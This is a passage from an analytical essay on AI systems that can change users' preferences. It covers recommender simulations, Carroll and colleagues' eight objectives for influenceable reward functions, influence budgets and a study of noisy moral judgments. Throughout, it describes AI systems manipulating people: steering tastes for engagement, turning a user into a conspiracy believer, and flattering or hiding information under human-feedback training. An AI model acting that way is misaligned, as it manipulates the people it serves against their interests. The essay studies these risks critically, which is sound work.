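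Each of Anna's evenings of video is worth 4 by her initial tastes and 8 by her later tastes, so the distance is 4. If a random feed would have raised that worth to 5, the distance from that baseline is 3.

Carroll and colleagues train a recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure the value of its choices by the user's current tastes, her initial tastes and her natural tastes. In their experiments, the three scores had equal weight. They correspond to an own-time score, an earlier-preference score and an inaction baseline, so the sum is a compromise between several of the standards that lead to different judgments about Anna.

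### The simulation results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They represented tastes as directions on a circle. All users started with tastes near 130°, but they became more predictable around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. The table shows average scores when the researchers used the simulation's true rules.

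| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender trained only on engagement scored highest when its users' choices were judged by the tastes it had given them, but slightly below zero when they were judged by the users' initial tastes. The penalty raised the second score to 6.21 but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

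In practice, a developer would have to rely on the learned model instead of the true rules. That model overestimated how well the long-term recommender without a penalty did by users' initial tastes, scoring it 1.28 when the correct figure was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders with and without a penalty in the right order.

These results show that the method can work in a setup designed so that changing people's tastes benefits the recommender. They don't show that real recommenders behave this way, or that real tastes follow similar rules. They are also weak evidence that the baselines are the right ones, because the penalized long-term system, which had the highest total across the three columns, was trained to maximize that total.

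### Who chooses the baseline

In this method, the designer decides which changes are safe. Carroll and colleagues defend their choice of safe changes mainly as a precaution. Their ideal baseline is how a person's tastes would develop if she had access to all content, could process it, and controlled how her own preferences changed. Since nobody can observe such a person, they use random recommendations, which at least prevent the system from steering users. They accept that this will sometimes penalize harmless changes, and they don't want a system that actively keeps people's tastes fixed.

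However, a random feed differs a lot from having no recommender. Users in Kalra's study spent much less time on the platform when their feeds were random, and those most affected moved to other apps. Anna might have gone back to rehearsals. Users in the simulation can't leave, so their "natural" tastes are those of someone who keeps watching whatever the feed shows.

The distance also covers only the items that the recommender can offer. It compares the value of Anna's videos under different tastes, which gives 4. This differs from her loss of 6 by her earlier preferences because it leaves out the cello. The penalty could be just as large if the app had taught her to love string quartets. The distance is sensible as a warning that someone should look more closely, but not as a measure of harm.

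A designer who asked users to vote on the baseline would still be responsible for it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that no method of combining people's preferences is value-neutral, because someone must still decide, for example, what people will vote on. The system may also have already changed the voters' tastes.

### Khosrowi and Beck's argument

Carroll and colleagues assume that a model can infer preferences from choices, and that satisfying those preferences, judged by one baseline or another, is a proxy for value. In *Like It or Not* (2026), the philosophers Donal Khosrowi and Lukas Beck question both assumptions for recommender research as a whole. They say researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating what users prefer and using the estimate to recommend good items. This description also offers a justification for recommenders, that they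 make people better off by satisfying their preferences.

Khosrowi and Beck argue that the justification is defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Most of the research, they write, refers only vaguely to old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they call for philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists to develop a better foundation.

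Their argument does not rule out other defences. A company could say that it offers a service people are free to use, without claiming that the service improves their lives. It could also adopt Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and treat clicks as rough evidence of preferences. The company would then need to check clicks against something else, most obviously the usual measures of success.

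Engagement is the most common of these. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that standard measures, such as the share of recommendations people click on, assume that people's behaviour shows how satisfied they are. A study of X shows how this can go wrong. In the study, 715 American users answered a survey about their values and let researchers collect their feeds through a browser extension, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*斯坦福大学研究*, 2026). The algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with the users' values. The researchers suggest that this may be because people reply to posts they dislike (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). If so, the system treats an angry reply as a reason to show someone more of what made her angry. X's former head of product has said that the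 company has since cut such recommendations by an order of magnitude. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) found that toxic posts also attract engagement by making people curious, and that people spent less time on social media when researchers hid such posts.

The sleep reminders were meant to get people to bed, but people watched for longer, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better matching between users and videos. That explanation may be right, but someone may prefer a celebrity video to any other video and still prefer to be asleep, and the score only compares videos with one another.

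Asking people whether they are satisfied avoids some of these mistakes, and measuring time spent is a poor substitute. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, while reports of good experiences across the three platforms fell slightly. Gauthier and colleagues found more engagement but no significant change in well-being.

But the answers may also depend on the feed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 per cent, while the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38. Perhaps people who enjoy algorithmic feeds use social media more, or perhaps heavy use gives people a taste for them. We can't tell which from a single poll. If heavy use does create the taste, users' satisfaction would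 be partly caused by the feed it is supposed to assess.

Later regret may be better evidence than satisfaction, but a user can only regret missing something if she has some idea of what it would have been like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes by trying what a provider chooses to offer her. She learns from *consumption surprise*, the difference between how much she expected to enjoy something and how much she did. The provider can keep selling to her while offering only combinations that are not expected to surprise her, and then her mistaken view of her tastes doesn't change.

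Anna at least remembers the quartet. Someone who installed the app at twelve and never took up an instrument might have loved playing one, but if the feed keeps showing her roughly what she expects, she has little reason to suspect it. She would express no regret in a survey, and the company could report that she was satisfied.

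## Choosing an objective for AI systems that can change preferences

Suppose the company behind Anna's app no longer wants to rely on satisfaction surveys and asks its engineers to train the recommender for its users' good. The engineers have to turn that request into an *objective*, a rule that scores the system's behaviour so that training can favour whatever scores highest. Developers usually build the objective from a single reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and assume that this function never changes. But if the system can change what Anna wants, the engineers have several reward functions to choose from, and each choice encourages different kinds of influence.

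### A reward function that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this choice. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual description of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. They add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's action can change the cognitive state as well as the world, so the model needs a probability for every step of the form

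(state, θ) + action → (next state, next θ).

They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best by every reward function that the person could come to have.

Their main example is Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores each showing at −100, and he applies that score even to times when he would be a believer. As a believer, he scores each showing at +100. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that leaving him alone always scores 0. If we score each step by the preferences Bob has when it begins, then showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps in a row scores

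−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2).

The total is −100 for one step, 0 for two and +100 for three. A system that counts three or more steps therefore gains by turning Bob into a believer. The same three steps score −300 by his ordinary preferences and +300 by a believer's.

Someone might object that if becoming a believer is so bad, ordinary Bob should have scored the first step far below −100, low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's forever.

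We can't avoid the problem by treating θ as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function for everything, either. Somebody would still have to decide how that function scores a conspiracy video shown to a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove that once every possible course of events has a score, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard methods then apply, so the hard part is choosing how to score.

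### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Six correspond to methods that other researchers use or have proposed, and Carroll's team devised the other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD.

| Objective | Rule | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the preferences the person has at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
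| Final reward | Score every step by the preferences she has at the end | People refine their judgments with time | Any influence that wins her over counts as a success |
| Initial reward | Score every step by the preferences she has at the start | An AI should have no reason to change preferences if the change can't affect its score | It can trap her in old preferences, change her anyway, or make her miserable |
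| Natural-shifts reward | Score each step by the preferences she would have had by then without the AI | People change in good ways by themselves | It gives no credit for helping her improve on that course, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but forbid anything that alters how her preferences would have developed | Without influence, real-time reward looks reasonable | Often only inaction is left |
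| Myopic reward | Score only the present step, by present preferences | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | It can still change her at once, and it is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Score every step by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody is confident that these are the right ones | Somebody has to choose them, and the AI can still move her away from them |
| ParetoUD | Do only what every possible set of preferences ranks at least as high as inaction | The AI should leave no version of her worse off | Often only inaction is left |

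Most of these objectives match standards for judging Anna's year. Real-time reward uses the own-time standard, final reward uses later preferences, and initial reward uses earlier ones. Natural-shifts reward uses the inaction baseline, as the penalty on "unsafe" changes of taste did. Constrained real-time reward combines that baseline with the own-time standard, and myopic reward applies the own-time standard to a single moment. Privileged reward includes idealized preferences, such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. ParetoUD resembles the rule that an influence is a benefit only if the earlier and later preferences agree, but it is stricter.

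Some of these objectives resemble the ones developers already use. Training a recommender on long-term engagement comes close to optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wanted when she clicked. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. The model can score better by flattering them or hiding information, which may help explain sycophancy. These comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, such as treating the people who rate answers as the system's users, when they are often different people.

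In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order a burger. An assistant trained to maximize her final satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt and is pleased with its help. This outcome would score well on final reward, but it would have horrified Alice when she made her original request.

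Maximizing real-time reward can also lead an AI system to influence a person in a way they would oppose under both their earlier and later preferences. Suppose one step has the following scores.

| | Leave her alone | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 0 |
| Changed preferences | 25 | 20 |

Under both sets of preferences, leaving her alone scores 5 points higher than influencing her at every step. Leaving her alone for all three steps gives a total real-time reward of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. But influencing her twice and then leaving her alone gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she gives everything higher scores once she has changed. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgment on which all her preferences agree. That seems right if the scores represent what she wants. If they measured pleasure, a hedonist could reasonably prefer the influence, since it would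 make her enjoy everything more. The result also depends on the units, as it did for Anna. If we divide the changed scores by five, to get 5 and 4, the same influence gives 0 + 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than the 15 for leaving her alone.

### Why initial preferences are not a safe target

A designer who wants to prevent manipulation may find initial reward the most attractive objective, because changing Anna's tastes can't change how the system scores her evenings. But it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. If he recovered, it would steer him back towards them, whatever he now wanted. Retraining the system on Bob's current preferences may not help either, since a believer will ask for more of the same. Similarly, if a man endorses his own unhealthy habits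 of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage habits he would otherwise have come to question.

A system can also change people by serving the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a young man who wants to be a poet. In their version, Derek wants this more than anything else, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant can push him into becoming a poet, and by his initial preferences it should. Once he is a poet, he comes to hate it, and by his new preferences each further step scores −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because its objective counts only his initial preferences.

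The change in Derek's preferences did not itself earn the assistant any reward. It came with the life that ranked highest by his original ambition, and the objective did not penalize the change. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the system would score his life by that ambition. Privileged reward also has this result if somebody decides that the ambition represents the real Derek.

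A system that optimizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone but turns Bob into a believer, while one that optimizes initial reward makes Derek a poet but leaves ordinary Bob alone. A designer therefore learns little about whether an objective will pass one test from seeing it pass the other. Few people would want an assistant that kept pushing a man into work he had come to hate, though one could dispute the verdict on Derek because he wanted to write poetry even if it made him unhappy.

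### The unanimity rule

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A way of behaving, π, passes this test if

expected score of π by R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction by R_θ, for every θ the person could reach.

The rule then discards any passing option if another passing option is better according to some preferences and equally good according to the rest. It picks one of the options that remain. It never compares the strength of different sets of preferences, so it avoids the problem of units.

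The rule permits influence when every version of the person would welcome it. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but will be glad of whichever career an AI system persuades Taylor to choose. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is best, but both would think staying undecided is worst, and so does Taylor now. The rule therefore permits the system to argue for either career.

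Few cases are as convenient. Ordinary Bob objects to every conspiracy video, so the rule forbids the system to show him any. The rule would also forbid Anna's recommender to lead her from the cello to videos, because she would be 6 worse off each evening by her earlier preferences. If she had already changed, it would forbid leading her back, because she would be 5 worse off each evening by her later preferences. It would allow the system to remove advertisements from clips she was going to watch anyway. The rule always allows inaction, because inaction is the baseline and can't score lower than the baseline. In ambiguous cases, inaction is often the only option the rule allows.

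The person also has a veto under every set of preferences she *could* come to have, not just those she will have. An AI that helped the abducted doctor care about her children again would fail the test, because the contented floor-scrubber would object. The more ways an AI can change someone, the more versions of her it must satisfy. A very persuasive system could therefore be unable to do anything useful, even if it would never use most of its powers of persuasion. That may be appropriate for a system nobody trusts, but it would rule out much teaching and therapy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option left, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

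### Planning further ahead

Engineers can also change the *horizon*, the number of future steps that count toward the score. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It can also leave the system with nothing to gain from influence, as in Bob's case when the horizon is one or two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about real-time reward and long horizons. Suppose an AI can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and its actions have predictable results. Suppose too that the average reward per step after the switch would eventually be higher than any the AI could achieve without it. If the horizon is long enough, the best plan always includes the switch, because the switch sacrifices a limited amount of reward while the advantage grows with every further step. This holds whether or not the person would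 have wanted to change.

A short horizon is also risky because it can favor clickbait, which gets a good response at once but teaches people to distrust what the system recommends. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube lengthened its horizon partly to reduce clickbait, and the test succeeded. Suppose a user who trusts her feed scores a solid news item at 6 and a piece of clickbait at 10, but after clickbait she scores the next item at only 1. A system that counts only one step chooses clickbait, even though over two steps clickbait twice (10 + 1 = 11) scores lower than news twice (6 + 6 = 12). But the best plan over two steps is news followed by clickbait (6 + 10 = 16), because a system that counts only two steps ignores what happens to her trust afterward.

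Lengthening a system's horizon to get rid of clickbait could also reward another kind of influence. A system that counts only the next click can't learn that making people addicted over several months leads to more clicks, but one that counts clicks over a whole year might. Carroll and colleagues raise this as a possibility and note that nobody has settled whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

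There may be no simple relation between the horizon, which is the number of steps the system counts, and the amount of influence. In one constructed case, leaving a person alone scores 1 at every step. Influencing the person scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence gives a higher total score only if the system counts between 6 and 15 steps. An engineer who found no influence at 5 steps and none at 20 could easily miss it at 10.

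A system's horizon can also be hard to tell. A system that picks the video with the highest predicted score can gradually learn which sequences of videos keep people watching, even though it looks short-sighted. This happens if it predicts how long the whole viewing session will last and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, it would end up behaving as if it had planned the whole session.

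### When the same numbers describe good and bad influence

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energize her. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores nudges at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. Carroll and colleagues designed this case to have the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with nudges in place of the conspiracy videos and the energized Diana in place of the believer.

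Any objective that uses only the numbers in the model must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would be glad if it got Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, because nudging her could be paternalistic, but their argument requires only that the right answer might differ between the two cases. If it does, no general formula for combining a person's reward functions can be right about both.

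A critic could say that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might distinguish them, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information from real people. One fact missing here is that Bob becomes a believer by accepting falsehoods, whereas Diana needn't be wrong about anything. The model combines beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state because current methods of learning from people's feedback can't reliably separate them. Designers who could separate them could judge Bob's case by what he would want if he knew the truth.

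That would not help with changes that involve no mistake. Anna's scores of 10, 4, 3 and 8 describe a woman whose app led her from the cello to videos. With the labels swapped, they describe a girl who loved videos until a teacher won her over to the cello. The teacher left her 6 points worse off each evening by her earlier preferences and 5 points better off by her later ones. People who welcome one change and regret the other must rely on something besides these numbers, such as a view about music or about how teachers and apps change people.

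### Legitimate change and meta-preferences

Some researchers would therefore limit how AI systems may change people, rather than score the results. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. In her view, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Final reward fails the first requirement because it counts any lasting change as acceptable, and initial reward fails the second when it locks people into their initial preferences.

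Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person determined it for herself. By this criterion, what the sect did to the doctor was clearly illegitimate. The criterion is harder to apply to Anna, who chose to open the app every evening but didn't choose what it would do to her tastes. Schoolchildren determine little about how their tastes change, yet much of their education seems legitimate. And Parfit's young Russian socialist determined his own future by binding his later self, who then had less control over his own life. Legitimacy also differs from welfare, because an illegitimate influence can leave someone better off. Irving's manipulation, for example, kept Tonya away from an abusive partner.

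In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) would look to the person's own meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have and how they may change. For example, a man may wish he didn't have racist instincts. Franklin and colleagues distinguish ordinary preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, and they think any account of the ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences.

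They also use meta-preferences to question idealization, which usually assumes that calm reflection shows what a person really wants. But she might think that her true preferences emerge when she is angry or in love. They think her meta-preferences should help decide which conditions count as ideal. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This is sensible, but somebody then has to weigh the two preferences against each other.

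To apply this approach to Anna, we would need to know what she wanted her tastes to be and which ways of changing them she accepted. We would also need to choose the date from which to take these meta-preferences, because an AI system can influence them too. Diana's case shows how quickly this could happen. While she is tired, she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her, but after one successful nudge, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. The trainer produced this meta-preference, and because of it she would give her permission if the trainer asked after the first workout.

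The designer could record Diana's meta-preferences at the start and keep to them. This protects her from a trainer that gains permission by changing her meta-preferences, but it brings back lock-in, since she may later have good reasons to change her mind about what kinds of help she wants. Requiring her permission both before and after the nudge would be safer, but would often rule it out.

Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model. Its reward functions score what the AI does but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. If they could, ordinary Bob could object to becoming a believer as well as to the videos. But the believer could also score that change, and he would presumably approve of it.

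Franklin and colleagues also say that people have good reason to accept influence that is not manipulative, is meant to serve their best interests and helps them pursue their goals. As with Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, we can't apply these conditions to Anna without already knowing what her best interests are.

### An influence budget

In Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, the limit on influence takes a mathematical form. They think AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should control how they do it. They find ParetoUD too conservative, because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their system tries to increase a person's well-being, as well as it can estimate it, but may only use methods that satisfy five constraints:

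- *Inner coherence*: it doesn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she doesn't reject the result too strongly by the preferences she has at the end.
- *Bounded influence*: it doesn't change her preferences by more than a set amount.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

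Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but designers choose them, unlike the meta-preferences Franklin and colleagues have in mind. Several of the constraints have familiar weaknesses on their own. Anna would satisfy reflective endorsement, since she is content, and inner coherence, since she no longer regrets her evenings. But a system must satisfy all five constraints, so her contentment is not enough. Epistemic integrity would also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences.

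Bounded influence does most of the work in a case like Anna's. It compares her preferences with those she would be expected to have under some baseline. At each time *t*,

distance(*t*) = gap between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline.

The sum of these distances must not exceed a budget, B, and no single distance may exceed a limit, δ.

Take, for example, Anna's score for the cello minus her score for videos, which the app changed from 6 to −5. Suppose this difference would have stayed at 6 without the app, and that the app lowered it by one point a month for eleven months. The monthly distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, which add up to 66. If the budget is 60, the app exceeds it in the eleventh month. With a limit of δ = 2, the app would have to stop in the third month.

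Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits how far Anna's preferences may be from the baseline at any time. It would forbid a change of 3 points spread over thirty years and allow a change of 2 points overnight. A lasting change also uses up more of the budget every month, so a piano program that made a pupil value music one point more would exceed a budget of 60 after five years, even if it did nothing more to her tastes. And since the formula compares *expected* preferences, a system equally likely to move Anna five points towards the cello or five points towards videos would seem to have no influence. Better formulas could probably fix these problems, and Kanwal and Tran offer theirs only as a starting point.

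The baseline is harder to choose. They suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational ones. Pre-emption is again a problem. If the baseline includes a rival's app that would have changed Anna just as much, the distance is zero and her own app has used none of its budget. Using a baseline without any recommender means someone has to guess what her life would have been like.

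Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. The woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs might want to go hungry all her life if nobody intervened. A program that helped her want enough to eat would use up its budget as quickly as one that made her want even less. Designers could give the first program a larger budget, but only if they had already decided that the change would be good for her.

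### Telling a change of mind from noise

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows a person's reward functions and how they change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective would be difficult even with perfect knowledge. An influence budget can't rely on such knowledge and has to measure how far someone's preferences have moved. If we learn her preferences by asking her to choose between options, some of her answers will vary even though nothing important about her has changed.

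Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using judgments about who should receive a kidney. In each session, people made 60 choices, each between two imaginary patients. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, life years they would gain and number of dependent children. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who had paid attention and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

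On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when they found the choice difficult and when they were weighing more of the patients' features. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

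Keswani and colleagues then divided people by how steady their answers were and how steady their models were, splitting each measure at the median.

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Because they split at the median, about half the participants had to count as less steady on each measure, so these figures don't measure how many people were unsteady in absolute terms. They are more useful for comparing how people changed. Those with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 people with steadier models and less steady answers used many features throughout and weighed them in much the same way. For the 153 people who were less steady on both measures, the features that mattered most changed a great deal.

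The same pattern of answers can have different causes. People who came to use fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, and then an AI should follow their later answers. But they may instead have been tired of comparing kidney patients, and then their earlier answers are better. The people whose weights kept shifting may have been answering carelessly, or considering each case afresh because so much was at stake. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, even if they collect them repeatedly.

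This uncertainty made the participants harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for those who were steadier on both. For the less steady group, predictions also got worse over time in three of four tests.

The study lasted only days, not a year, and concerned imaginary patients rather than the participants' own lives. But it is good evidence that people's expressed preferences can vary a fair amount when nobody is trying to change them. An influence budget would need to allow for that variation, so a system that changed someone slowly could go undetected. A randomized trial would show the average change, but not whether a particular user had changed her mind, become tired or come under the system's influence.

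Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This should help with careless answers, since someone who ticked the wrong patient will usually say so. It may help less when an AI system has changed what people want, because the system may also have changed the reasons they give, as when Ravi said he had always found radio plays slow.
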